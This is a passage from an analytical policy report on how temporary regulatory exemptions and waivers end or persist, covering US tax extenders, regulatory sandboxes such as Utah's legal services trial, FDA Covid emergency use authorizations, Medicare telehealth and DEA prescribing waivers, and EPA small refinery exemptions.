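The resulting law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, made most of the main individual cuts permanent. Among these, the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) lists lower income tax rates, a larger standard deduction, a larger child tax credit and a 20 per cent deduction for the owners of many unincorporated businesses. The law also made bonus depreciation permanent at 100 per cent.

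Congress also made some temporary tax increases permanent. The 2017 law had suspended personal exemptions and the deduction for unreimbursed job expenses through 2025, and the new law made both suspensions permanent, except for teachers' expenses.

The deduction for mortgage insurance premiums and a larger transfer of rum taxes to Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, which were among the provisions that lapsed at the end of 2021, also came back in 2026, this time permanently. At the same time, Congress created new temporary deductions for tips, overtime pay and car loan interest that run from 2025 to 2028.

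Congress let the enhanced health-insurance tax credits expire at the end of 2025. It had introduced them in 2021 as pandemic relief, to give people more help with premiums for insurance bought on the Affordable Care Act exchanges, and had extended them once. The enhanced credits limited premiums to 8.5 per cent of income and covered households above the previous income ceiling of four times the poverty level. Democrats demanded another extension during a 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 but did not get one. The smaller original credits remain in permanent law.

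The enhanced credits ended even though more than 20 million people received them. After control of Congress changed, supporters needed votes from a party that had opposed the credits from the start. If the increase had been permanent, opponents would have had to pass a repeal, which is harder than letting the credits expire.

The enhanced credits, the credit for hiring disadvantaged workers and the special write-off for motor-racing tracks were all still expired on 14 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions That Expired in 2025* (2026). Congress may yet revive them. Bloomberg Government reported in *Expired Tax Breaks Spur Corporate Push for Retroactive Fixes* (2026) that lobbyists for racetracks and film studios were seeking renewal within a week of the deadline, and that Congress has regularly let such provisions lapse for a year or longer before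 reviving them.

### The ban on internet taxes

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 shows that a temporary measure can become permanent without the influence of federal budget scoring. The act initially barred state and local governments for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access and from taxing online sales more heavily than other sales. Because the lost revenue belonged to the states, Congress had much less reason to hide the cost by choosing a short term.

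The ban lapsed briefly in 2001, and Congress extended it to November 2003. It then lapsed for more than a year until Congress restored it retroactively in December 2004. In 2007 Congress extended it for another seven years, and later attached short extensions to spending bills. A trade law made the ban permanent in February 2016, more than 17 years after it began. By then, the industry it was meant to protect in its early years included some of the largest companies in the world.

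The same law contained an exemption that did end. States that had taxed internet access before the ban could continue under a grandfather clause, and seven still had this right in 2016. The permanent law ended that right on 30 June 2020. The companies and customers who benefited from the ban had sought its extension for years, while the grandfather clause benefited only a few states. Congress also gave those states four years to replace the money.

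### How far tax breaks resemble safety waivers

Tax breaks and safety waivers both benefit a few holders at the expense of many other people. The internet tax ban is even more like a regulatory exemption, because Congress was suspending other governments' power to burden an industry.

But Congress often sets a tax break to expire soon to reduce its official cost, even when its supporters want it to last. A safety waiver usually has little effect on the federal budget, so an official who limits one to a year is more likely to intend it to end then. Congress also renewed dozens of provisions in a single vote, whereas an agency usually has to give reasons for renewing a particular waiver. The 87 per cent continuation rate for tax breaks may therefore overstate how often safety waivers are continued.

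A lapse also costs the holder of a safety waiver more than the holder of a tax break. If a tax break expires in January and Congress renews it retroactively in December, the company claims the full year's benefit on its tax return. But the dairy has to pay an inspector from the day its waiver expires or break the law. A retroactive renewal could cancel a penalty, but it could not refund the inspector's wages. So the dairy will press harder for a renewal before the end date, or for a holdover rule that keeps the waiver in force during the gap.

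Tax breaks and safety waivers also do different kinds of harm. A wasteful tax break loses roughly the estimated amount of revenue, and Congress can end it later at little extra cost. An accident might end a safety waiver faster than any budget estimate would, but only after people had been hurt.

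## What happened when sandbox trials reached their time limits?

Sandbox trials are more like safety waivers than tax breaks are, because a regulator admits each firm, supervises it and decides what it may do afterwards. When a trial ends, the firm may get a full licence or more time, or shut the service down, or the regulator may change the rule for everyone.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox in 2016 largely to help firms get a full licence. An unlicensed firm could get a restricted licence, test its product on a limited number of customers, usually for no more than six months, and then ask the FCA to lift the restrictions. In 2017 the FCA reported that about 90 per cent of the firms that had completed tests in its first cohort were moving towards a wider launch. The share of all accepted firms was lower, because six of the 24 never tested anything. Most firms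 with restricted licences went on to get full ones, which put them under the ordinary rules. The 90 per cent figure doesn't measure how often exemptions continued, since a firm can stay in business after its special treatment ends.

### More time while the law changes

South Korea's financial sandbox, which began in 2019, exempts selected services from particular financial rules for up to two years, renewable once for up to two more. Because four years may be too short to change a statute, a 2021 amendment lets a firm ask the government to change the rule that blocks its service. If the government agrees, the exemption can continue for up to another eighteen months while it changes the rule, for a maximum of five and a half years.

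KB Kookmin Bank used the scheme in 2019 to start a budget mobile phone service, a business that banks could not normally enter. The bank got an extension in 2021, and in 2023 the financial regulator agreed to let banks run such services permanently.

Under a similar law, the dairy could keep its sensor for up to eighteen months while the food agency rewrote the milk rule, but only once the agency had decided to rewrite it. This is much stricter than an ordinary holdover, which lasts until the agency decides. But officials who have promised to change a rule will find it awkward to conclude later that the service is unsafe.

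### Closing early and widening early

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued no-action letters, in which it promised not to take enforcement action over specified conduct. It gave the first in 2017 to Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, and gave the company a second in 2020, for three years. In 2022 Upstart asked to end the second letter early so that it could change its model without waiting for the bureau's review, which suggests that protection may not be worth keeping when it comes with close supervision. The bureau agreed, and a few months later it rescinded the policies behind its no-action letters and its own sandbox.

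Arizona's financial sandbox, created in 2018, gave each firm two years to test, with a possible extension for firms that were applying for a licence. The European Union's pilot regime for trading and settling securities on blockchains has applied since March 2023. It allows firms' permissions to last up to six years, so none can reach that limit before March 2029. Under the original regulation, the EU could respond to a review by extending the regime by up to three years, making it permanent or ending it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to widen the regime and loosen its limits.

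### Utah's two-year trial of legal services

The Utah legal services sandbox is a more detailed example of how a programme can outlive its end date. In most American states, only a lawyer may advise people on their own legal problems, and only lawyers may own a law firm. In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court, which regulates legal practice in the state, began letting selected firms depart from one or both rules under supervision. It hoped that outside investors, trained nonlawyers and software would help people who could not afford a lawyer.

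Under the court's order, which the Utah Supreme Court (2025) later reprinted for a reform committee, the programme would expire after two years unless the court expressly continued it. Another clause allowed a firm in good standing that seemed to pose little risk to keep operating after the two years, even if the office that supervised it closed. A successful participant could therefore continue doing what other firms could not after the trial ended.

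In May 2021, nine months into its two-year sandbox trial, the Utah Supreme Court voted unanimously to extend the programme to the end of August 2027. In Utah Courts' *Utah Supreme Court to Extend Regulatory Sandbox to Seven Years*, Chief Justice Matthew Durrant said the reforms needed "sufficient time to truly work". By then the court had received 47 applications and authorised 26 firms, and the supervising office had seen no evidence of harm.

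It had not had much chance to see any. By that July, only 14 of 30 authorised firms were offering services to the public, according to *An Interim Evaluation of Utah’s Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025), written for IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver.

Durrant was probably right that two years was too short. A new kind of law firm has to raise money, hire staff and find clients before anyone can measure its effect on them. But the original order had also promised a careful evaluation of the whole programme after two years, and the court added five years without one. Two extensions of two and a half years each would have allowed as much time, with a decision halfway through.

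### A narrower sandbox

By March 2023 the court had authorised 49 firms. About three-quarters of the participants were in the lowest-risk category, in which lawyers still did the legal work but outsiders could own part of the firm or share its fees. The Utah State Bar, the lawyers' professional body, argued that participants should do more for people of limited means and should pay for their own regulation. The regulating office cost about $384,000 a year, and the court expected fees to bring in only about $25,000 in the first year.

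The court agreed with much of this. From July 2023 it planned to admit only firms that could reach people the market served badly. It introduced background checks, required nonlawyer owners to accept some of the duties that lawyers owe their clients, and moved the office's daily administration to the Bar. In Utah the rivals who still had to obey the rules were already organised and obtained tighter conditions, but the court continued the programme and kept the final say over who could join.

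At first, firms already in the sandbox did not have to meet the new test. The court ended that concession in September 2024, after finding that some firms were using their authorisation to suggest that the court endorsed them and that a sizeable group had no meaningful business in Utah. To stay, each existing participant now had to show that its service could reach underserved people in Utah and that its effect there was substantial relative to its overall reach. A small firm that mainly served Utah could qualify even with a modest number of clients.

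The court could remove a whole category of firms because it learned little from them and they took up staff time, without having to prove that each had harmed a client. Removing them would have been much harder if they had held permanent licences, which is a good argument for temporary permission.

Entrepreneurs and investors also lost interest as the rules kept changing, according to an August 2026 draft report by the reform committee's working group on legal technology (Utah Supreme Court, 2026). When a regulator adjusts a trial as it learns, the trial becomes less attractive to join, and the firms that stay away may be the ones the regulator most wanted to test.

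### Leaving the sandbox while keeping the exemption

Removal from the sandbox changed nothing for some firms. The court suspected that several had never needed authorisation, because they did not practise law in Utah or their arrangements already complied with the ordinary rules.

For others, removal would have exposed their lawyers to professional discipline. The court offered to protect those lawyers if they carried on under the same business arrangement. They could not transfer the protection to other lawyers or use it for a new business model, but the court set no end date for it. This works like a grandfather clause, since the lawyers remain exempt from the original rule after their firm leaves the sandbox.

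A simple count of departures would therefore overstate how many exemptions ended. The office's monthly reports had included withdrawals and terminations, but a table with much less information replaced the reports in 2025, just after the court had ordered the largest round of removals.

The 2020 order had offered a licence to practise outside the sandbox to any firm that showed its services were safe, but five years later Cornett and colleagues found that there was no route to a permanent licence. After a year of satisfactory work, a firm could apply for an annual licence with lighter reporting, but it remained in the sandbox. Some firms told the evaluators that they had hesitated to take part because they did not know what would follow.

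The dairy would be in the same position if its sensor passed every test but the agency had no procedure for approving sensors. The agency could only keep renewing the waiver or make the dairy rehire an inspector the trial had shown to be unnecessary. A time limit works better if the regulator decides before the trial starts what a firm must prove and what it will receive if it succeeds.

### What the trial measured

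By January 2024 the firms had provided 76,216 services, about four-fifths of them through lawyers, lawyers' employees or document software with a lawyer involved. The office had received nine complaints that it linked to possible harm, or one for every 8,468 services. (The evaluation also counts 14 complaints of every kind, but its rate of one in 4,011 implies 19.)

That rate is low but hard to interpret. Someone with a badly drafted will may never find out, and someone with a mishandled immigration case may not know whom to blame. The low rate could therefore reflect good services, satisfied but badly advised clients, or clients who did not complain. Nobody collects comparable figures for ordinary law firms.

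Audits come closer to measuring quality, because independent lawyers read a firm's case files. The office had completed three by March 2023, and all three found the services at least satisfactory. It had completed no more by January 2024, and in September 2024 the court told it to restart the audits.

The evaluators also had some connection to the programme. Cornett and colleagues acknowledge that the court based its sandbox largely on a model that IAALS had published in 2019. They are nevertheless frank about the programme's weaknesses, including its limited data on quality, small staff and reliance on volunteers.

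The trial produced even less evidence of benefit. In March 2023 the court admitted that it had "very little data" on whether the reforms were helping consumers, and it told firms to send every client a short survey. In its interim report of February 2026, the reform committee concluded that no firm with nonlawyer owners had shown a measurable effect on access to justice (Utah Supreme Court, 2026). The programme was meant to improve access to justice, and the court had admitted firms of this kind most often.

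### What the reform committee proposes

In 2025, more than two years before the new end date, the court asked the committee to recommend permanent rules that would build on what had worked. The early start gives the court time to consult the public and change its rules before August 2027, so it should not need another extension merely because the replacement is late. It also means that the end of the sandbox need not end the exemptions. The main proposals differ in how closely they follow what the firms tested:

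| Rule relaxed | What happened in the sandbox | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Only lawyers may own law firms | Most participants used this exemption, with no measured effect on access to justice | Allow nonlawyers to own up to 49 per cent, with registration instead of vetting |
| Only lawyers may give legal advice: trained volunteers and caseworkers | A few organisations trained people to give free advice on subjects such as housing and debt | A limited licence for each trained person |
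| Only lawyers may give legal advice: software | The court authorised three firms whose software involved a lawyer | Permit any legal technology that carries prescribed warnings |

The ownership proposal, still preliminary in February 2026, is a compromise. Arizona abolished its ban on nonlawyer ownership, but the Utah Supreme Court's *Rule 5.4 Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the working group's view that Utah will keep its own rule, partly because Arizona's approach requires so much oversight. Under the options before the group, owners would owe duties to clients, firms would have to tell clients about nonlawyer ownership, and the court would review the change later. A 49 per cent cap on nonlawyer ownership would leave lawyers in control. But replacing vetting with registration would remove a safeguard that was in place throughout the trial, so the trial's low complaint rate is weak evidence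 for registration.

The proposal for trained advisers keeps more of the tested arrangement. The advisers would work only in authorised subjects, help clients for free, and take a course that a Utah lawyer helped design. There is little evidence about their work in court. In the committee's survey, 92 per cent of the judges and court commissioners who replied had never encountered such an adviser.

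The software proposal goes furthest beyond what the trial tested. The court authorised only one firm to provide legal services with little or no lawyer involvement, and that firm withdrew before serving anyone. All three software firms covered by the draft report involved a lawyer to some extent. Yet the draft rule would let companies offer legal services through any technology, including AI, if they warned users that the tool is not a lawyer, that it can make mistakes and that what users tell it is not confidential. The draft leaves open whether to require a lawyer's involvement as well.

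The working group has a serious reason for going beyond its own evidence. When the sandbox opened, the public had no access to a commercially significant AI model for generating text. By 2025, AI systems could handle complex legal tasks, and people were using them directly, without any provider applying to join the sandbox. States rarely prosecute such services for practising law without a licence. The group argues that if the ban is already failing, an exception with compulsory warnings would give users some protection and remove a legal risk that discourages useful products.

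But warnings do not make the advice more accurate. The draft would let harmed users sue, though the working group itself doubts that people who represent themselves could afford to. An exception for every provider would also end the reporting and audits that showed the court what sandbox firms were doing.

Texas and Colorado offer two other models. A permanent Texas statute exempts software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. Colorado regulators have promised that for three years they will not prosecute providers that meet conditions including oversight by a lawyer. The promise excludes cases about imprisonment, safety and child custody. Colorado's model fits the evidence from Utah better, because it keeps a lawyer involved and requires another decision when the three years end. The Utah group prefers a permanent rule, partly because providers want certainty and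 partly because adopting one involves public consultation.

Participants' investments also affect the discussion. In February 2026 the technology group listed as a possible action checking any new rule against current participants to protect services with "investment-backed expectations". This is a mild form of the reliance problem. It seems fair to consider firms that followed the court's conditions for years, but the court admitted them to an experiment with an end date, and their spending does not show that the experiment worked.

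In its draft, the technology group advises against keeping the sandbox open to wait for fully autonomous legal services. If a company later seeks a licence for such a service, the group suggests that the court work with the office that runs Utah's separate AI programme. The draft was still under discussion in September 2026.

Closure may matter most to firms that fit none of the proposed rules. In February the committee named two such firms, Elysium Legal and Rasa Legal, which helps people clear their criminal records. Rasa has since left the sandbox by choice. Elysium would have to follow the ordinary rules again after August 2027 unless the court writes a rule that covers it or lets it continue, as the 2020 order allowed.

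## Did emergency medical authorizations and pandemic waivers end?

The emergency use authorizations that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued for Covid tests, drugs and vaccines had no set end date, unlike the Utah court's sandbox, which had one that the court later moved. Each authorization lasts until FDA revokes it or the health secretary ends the declaration that allows it. The secretary did not decide to end the Covid declarations until June 2026.

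A company normally needs FDA's approval, clearance or licence to sell a new medical product, but section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the agency set that requirement aside in an emergency. The secretary of health, homeland security or defence first determines that a threat exists or could arise. The health secretary then declares that the threat justifies emergency use of a type of product. After that, FDA can authorize individual products of that type. For Covid, the health secretary issued three declarations in February and March 2020 for diagnostic tests, respirators and other devices, according to FDA's *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations for Medical Devices*. A fourth, on 27 March, covered drugs and biological products such as vaccines.

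FDA can authorize a product for emergency use without proof that it works. The agency must find it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate, approved alternative is available. Ordinary drug approval requires substantial evidence of effectiveness, usually from controlled trials. Each emergency authorization also carries conditions, such as giving patients a fact sheet and reporting side effects.

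Most Covid authorizations lacked high-quality data, according to a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* described in *Most COVID-related EUAs backed by low-quality data, review finds*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The study also found that FDA had revoked the authorizations of 17 products over problems with effectiveness or safety. Healthcare Dive reported that 32 of the 54 device authorizations in the study had no documented supporting evidence. The researchers accepted weak evidence at the start of a crisis but wanted FDA to ask for more once several similar products were on sale. That seems right, because a new Covid test adds much less when dozens are already available.

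### Why the authorizations outlived the emergency

The public health emergency that ended on 11 May 2023 was declared under a different law, the Public Health Service Act. The health secretary had to renew it every 90 days or it would lapse. By contrast, a declaration under section 564 generally continues until the secretary ends it, as FDA's *FAQs* explain.

Under Gersen's test, a measure is temporary if it expires without anyone acting. The public health emergency was temporary in this sense, but the authorizations were close to permanent because they were due to end only when someone decided to end them, and that decision had no deadline.

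Two months before the public health emergency ended, the secretary also broadened the legal basis for the authorizations. The 2020 determination was based on an existing emergency, but from March 2023 a significant potential for Covid to cause one was enough, a condition much easier to meet year after year. An influenza determination first issued in April 2013 was still in use in July 2024, when officials amended it to allow emergency instructions for an antiviral drug, according to FDA's *FY2024 MCMi Program Update*.

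When H1N1 swine flu spread in 2009, an emergency declaration expired after a year unless the secretary renewed it. Congress removed that limit in 2013. FDA authorized antiviral drugs, diagnostic tests and respirators for the flu starting in April 2009, and the authorizations all ended on 23 June 2010, when the government let the flu emergency expire.

The limit was probably not the main reason the flu authorizations ended so quickly. That pandemic turned out milder, FDA could license the vaccine as a new strain of ordinary flu vaccine, and the two main antivirals already had approval for other patients. Few companies depended on emergency status. The maker of peramivir, an intravenous antiviral for hospital patients, did. The drug lost its authorization with the others, and FDA did not approve it until December 2014.

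With a one-year limit, the health secretary would have had to renew each Covid declaration six times by mid-2026. The secretary would surely have done so in 2021 and 2022. By 2024 the secretary would have had a harder time explaining why hundreds of tests still needed emergency authorization, and could have renewed the declaration for fewer products.

### What became of 643 authorizations

FDA had issued 643 Covid authorizations by the end of September 2025. The counts below come from FDA's annual report for 2022, its 2024 report and its *FY 2025 MCM Program Update*.

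| Product type | Issued by September 2022 | Issued by September 2025 | Revoked, October 2023 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 486 | 554 | 38 |
| Drugs and biological treatments | 17 | 22 | 9 |
| Vaccines | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Other devices | 62 | 63 | 0 |
| Total | 569 | 643 | 50 |

The totals for authorizations issued include those that have since ended. An "umbrella" authorization counts once even if it covers many brands of surgical mask, so the totals understate the number of products, which ran into the thousands.

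New authorizations had almost stopped before the secretary ended the declarations. FDA issued 66 in the year to September 2022, 50 the next year, then 23, then one. Existing authorizations ended much more slowly, especially for tests. Citeline's *New FDA List Shows 18 COVID-19 Tests With Traditional Authorization* reported that more than 400 other tests were still on the market under emergency authorizations.

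These authorizations never come up for renewal, so they have no continuation rate, but the share that ends each year is a similar measure. FDA revoked 21 test authorizations in the year to September 2024 and 17 in the year after. If about 400 were in force throughout, an average of slightly under 5 per cent ended each year, and at that rate half would still be in force after fourteen years. Many makers had probably already stopped selling their tests, so the number of authorizations overstates how much people still relied on them.

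Medicines left emergency status faster. *Comparison of regulatory approval system for medicines in emergency* followed 23 medicines that FDA had authorized by the end of July 2023. Five had full approval by then, 13 still had only emergency authorization, and the other five had lost it. FDA has since revoked a dozen authorizations for drugs, blood plasma and vaccines, so most of the 13 have probably lost theirs too, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same products.

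FDA ended some authorizations quickly because of new evidence. It authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for Covid patients in March 2020 and revoked the authorization that June, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. Several antibody treatments later stopped working as the virus changed, and FDA withdrew permission to use them. Both decisions fit Gersen's argument about new information, even though FDA was not facing an end date. The data came largely from public trials and from laboratories tracking the virus, so FDA did not have to rely on the manufacturers' account.

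Drugs that worked could get ordinary approval, sometimes for one group of patients at a time. FDA approved tocilizumab for hospitalised adults in December 2022 but left children under the emergency authorization, according to its report for 2023. It has since approved the drug for some children too. FDA approved Paxlovid, an antiviral pill, for high-risk adults in May 2023, but adolescents can still get it only under the emergency authorization, according to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*. In these cases the exemption ended because the product met the normal rule, much as firms in the British financial sandbox went on to get full licences.

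### The vaccine revocations of 2025

FDA had authorized the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020 and Novavax's in July 2022, according to the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. It revoked all three authorizations on 27 August 2025. (The fourth Covid vaccine, Janssen's, had lost its authorization in 2023 at the company's request.)

On the same day, the agency approved Moderna's vaccine for higher-risk people aged six months and older, Pfizer's for those aged five and older, and Novavax's for those aged twelve and older. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said this fulfilled four promises, including ending the Covid emergency and demanding placebo-controlled trials, according to *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines* (2025) from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation.

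When FDA revoked the emergency authorizations, children under five could no longer get Pfizer's vaccine, which had no full approval for their age group. Healthy children under 12 had been able to get the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines only under those authorizations, so the revocation took away a product that the previous administration had judged worth having, and no approved version replaced it. Healthy teenagers and adults under 65 were no longer covered because, on the same day, FDA narrowed its full approvals of both vaccines, which had included everyone aged 12 and over.

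Kennedy's officials wanted stronger evidence of benefit in healthy people, a reasonable request after five years of use. But the previous administration already had much of the evidence on the vaccines and had kept them authorized. The change of government therefore explains the timing better than new information does, as Oh's account would predict.

### How the remaining authorizations are due to end

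On 29 June 2026, Kennedy determined that the circumstances justifying emergency use no longer existed. The Federal Register's *07/02/2026 Issue* (2026) contains the notices ending all four declarations. The device declarations, including the one for tests, end on 26 December 2026, and the drug and biological declaration ends on 29 June 2027. Until those dates, any authorization that FDA has not revoked stays in force.

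The health department said approved products were now widely available, people relied less on emergency ones and manufacturers had had several years to prepare, according to the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy. Kennedy said the decision would reinforce confidence that "emergency authorities are temporary and targeted". The department's three reasons applied about as well a year or two earlier. The declaration for tests will have lasted nearly seven years, more than half of them after the public health emergency ended.

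The government can still issue new emergency declarations. In August 2025, the health department issued one that allowed emergency authorization of animal drugs against the screwworm, a flesh-eating parasite. A September 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) did the same for treatments for severe pain in battlefield casualties.

FDA finalized its plan for ending the device authorizations in March 2023, long before anyone set an end date. The plan, *Transition Plan for Medical Devices Issued Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs)* (2023), called for 180 days' notice before a declaration ended, as Mondaq's *The FDA Finalizes Transition Plan for Medical Device Authorizations and Policies* describes. The 2026 notice gave 180 days.

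A manufacturer that wants to keep selling a device must apply for ordinary permission during the notice period. For most Covid tests this means a 510(k) submission, which must show that the test is about as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. If FDA accepts the submission for review before 26 December, it does not intend to object to continued sales while it decides, according to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026).

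This is a form of holdover. Acceptance means only that the file is complete enough to review, not that the device works, and the policy sets no maximum period. Still, it carries less risk than the holdover that kept the coach builders' seat-belt exemption in force for 412 days. The coach builders were asking for more time without shoulder belts, whereas a test maker has to ask FDA to judge its test by the normal standard and must stop selling it if FDA refuses. FDA also aims to make most 510(k) decisions within 90 days of its own review time, so few devices should stay in this position for years.

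The plan works only because manufacturers can qualify under the ordinary rules. FDA granted the first De Novo authorization for a Covid test in March 2021, and manufacturers could then use that test as a comparison for later ones. In October 2024 it granted another for a home test that detects both Covid and flu, and within a year it had cleared six more multi-virus home tests based on that decision. Utah's legal firms had no permanent licence to apply for because the court had not created one.

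FDA ended another group of pandemic exemptions much sooner. In 2020 it told manufacturers it would not enforce certain requirements, such as the usual filing before some changes to an approved device. It phased out most of those policies over the 180 days after the public health emergency ended. These exemptions were often narrower than an authorization for an unapproved product, so they were easier to withdraw. They also had a timetable for ending, which the authorizations lacked.

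For most tests, the authorizations seem to have lasted mainly because nobody had to decide whether to end them. Ending them in May 2023 would have caused real disruption, since so few tests had ordinary clearance. That argument for keeping them gets weaker each year, but the open-ended authorizations helped keep the number of cleared tests low. A company that could sell its test without clearance had little reason to pay for the studies that clearance requires. If the secretary had announced in 2023 that the declarations would end in 2025, manufacturers would have had two years' notice instead of six months.

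### Medicare video visits

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, had long paid for most video consultations only if the patient lived in a rural area and took the call at a clinic or hospital. In March 2020 Congress let the health department waive those limits during the public health emergency, so that patients anywhere could see a doctor from home.

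Congress has extended the waiver six times:

| Congress acted | New end date |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | 151 days after the public health emergency |
| December 2022 | 31 December 2024 |
| December 2024 | 31 March 2025 |
| March 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
| November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| February 2026 | 31 December 2027 |

The waiver lapsed on 1 October 2025, when the federal government shut down. Congress had put the waiver in the same bills as general government funding, and let it lapse because it could not agree on the funding, not because it wanted to end video visits. Congress restored the waiver retroactively when the shutdown ended in November, and did so again after a lapse of a few days in early 2026.

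Retroactive renewal works less well for Medicare telehealth than for a tax break. During the lapse, clinics had to decide whether to see patients by video without knowing if Medicare would ever pay. Some clinics cancelled appointments, and renewal in November could not make up for the appointments patients missed in October.

The evidence on the waiver is moderately favourable. In June 2023 the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, reported that areas with more telehealth had slightly better access to care for some patients, little change in quality and slightly higher costs. These findings reasonably support keeping video visits, perhaps with limits on what Medicare pays for them. They do little to explain why Congress renewed the waiver once for three months and another time for nearly two years.

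Cost is a better explanation than party disagreement for why Congress keeps extending the Medicare telehealth waiver instead of making it permanent. The waiver has supporters in both parties, but a short extension has a much lower official cost than a permanent change, as with the tax extenders. In December 2020, Congress permanently removed the rural limit on telehealth for mental health care and let patients receive it at home, provided they first saw the clinician in person. It has since postponed that condition each time it extended the general waiver.

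The waiver lasted partly because it worked and partly because ending it would have disrupted patients' care, but it had a series of end dates mostly for budget reasons. It has already outlasted its original purpose of keeping vulnerable people away from infection in waiting rooms, so it is permanent in practice, though Congress still has to renew it by the end of 2027.

### Prescribing controlled drugs by video

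A second waiver lets clinicians prescribe controlled drugs, such as stimulants, opioid painkillers and some sleeping pills, to patients they have never met in person. A 2008 law, the Ryan Haight Act, normally requires at least one physical examination first. The act includes an exception for public health emergencies, which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) applied from early 2020.

When the public health emergency ended, that exception ended too. DEA and the health department kept the exemption going by using another power in the act, which lets them write further exceptions by regulation. They have done so four times:

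| Extension | New end date |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 11 November 2023, with another year for existing patients |
| October 2023 | 31 December 2024 |
| November 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| Turn of the year 2025–26 | 31 December 2026 |

DEA tried to end the exemption. In March 2023 it proposed to bring back the in-person examination for stimulants and most opioids, and to limit most other remote prescriptions to a 30-day supply until the patient saw someone in person. It received more than 38,000 comments, many from patients and clinicians who feared that treatment would stop. The agency put off the decision and has since repeatedly extended the exemption, giving itself more time to write a permanent rule.

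That rule was already late before the pandemic. The 2008 act required DEA to create a special registration for clinicians who prescribe remotely, and in 2018 Congress gave it a year to finish. DEA missed the deadline and did not publish a full proposal until January 2025. If the registration had existed in 2020, clinicians could have moved to it when the emergency ended, and the exemption might have expired in 2023.

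Also in January 2025, DEA did issue a permanent rule for buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, that lets patients get up to six months' supply after a video or telephone consultation. The case for this rule was unusually strong because patients who cannot get the drug often return to more dangerous opioids. The case for stimulants is less clear. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted two executives of Done, an online clinic for attention disorders, over a scheme to supply Adderall to people who did not need it. DEA extended the exemption again a few weeks later. The crimes at Done show why the agency hesitated to make the exemption permanent as it stood, though they are not evidence against all remote prescribing.

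Indecision explains this exemption's length better than good results or a deliberate choice does. DEA has never concluded that the in-person examination is unnecessary for every controlled drug, but it has also been unwilling to reinstate it. The risk of disruption then made each deadline harder to enforce. Unless the agency acts again, the requirement returns on 1 January 2027, six days after the device declarations end. A test maker can keep selling while FDA reviews its application, but a patient whose only prescriber is in another state would need an in-person appointment before the next prescription.

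## Do waivers from environmental rules end?

In 2005, Congress exempted small oil refineries from a new renewable fuel requirement until 2011. The Environmental Protection Agency was still granting exemptions in August 2026, according to its *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026). The Covid authorizations lasted because nobody had to renew them, but a small refinery's exemption covers only one year, and the refinery must show hardship again to get another. These exemptions are therefore a good test of whether requiring repeated proof of need ends exemptions.

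### A two-year extension that kept going

The Renewable Fuel Standard requires a minimum volume of renewable fuel, mostly corn ethanol, in American transport fuel each year. Refiners and importers prove compliance with tradable credits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026). A refiner can earn credits by blending renewable fuel or buy them from someone who has. A refinery counts as small if it processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, whoever owns it, and many small refineries belong to multinational companies.

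EPA's *RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* describes three stages of the exemption. Every small refinery was exempt through 2010. Those where the Department of Energy found "disproportionate economic hardship" then got two more years. Since 2013, a refinery has had to petition for each year separately.

In its first study, in 2009, the department found no such hardship, reasoning that any refinery could buy credits in a competitive market. Congress told it to look again and consult the refineries. In its second study, in 2011, the department assumed that buying credits could cost a small refinery more than blending would, and it found hardship at 14 refineries. EPA extended their exemptions through 2012 and granted petitions from ten others for 2011 and nine for 2012.

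The law lets a small refinery petition for an extension "at any time" and sets no fixed limit on extensions. But EPA officials expected the programme to last only a couple of years, so they wrote no procedures for it, according to *Renewable Fuel Standard*, a 2022 audit by the Government Accountability Office.

### Thirteen years of petitions

The figures for 2013 to 2017 come from Krueger (2019), in *US EPA*, and those for 2018 come from the Congressional Research Service. The later rows add together EPA's decisions from August and November 2025 and from two rounds in August 2026, the first of which is in EPA (2026).

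| Fuel year | Petitions | Granted | Of which half exemptions | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 16 | 8 | – | 50% |
| 2014 | 13 | 8 | – | 62% |
| 2015 | 14 | 7 | – | 50% |
| 2016 | 20 | 19 | – | 95% |
| 2017 | 37 | 35 | – | 95% |
| 2018 | 42 | 31 | – | 74% |
| 2019 | 29 | 29 | 4 | 100% |
| 2020 | 30 | 24 | 17 | 80% |
| 2021 | 28 | 25 | 10 | 89% |
| 2022 | 26 | 22 | 16 | 85% |
| 2023 | 34 | 26 | 19 | 76% |
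| 2024 | 38 | 28 | 22 | 74% |
| 2025 | 34 | 29 | 11 | 85% |

(The rows up to 2018 show the position in 2019, before EPA and the courts reopened some of those decisions.)

For 2013 to 2015, EPA granted about half of refineries' petitions for exemption. It generally wanted a refinery to show both that the rule burdened it more than it did other refineries and that compliance threatened its viability. In December 2015 Congress directed the Department of Energy to recommend a half exemption for refineries that met either condition, but EPA gave full exemptions to refineries that met only one. EPA granted seven petitions for 2015 and 35 for 2017, and the exempted volume rose from 290 million credits to 1.82 billion.

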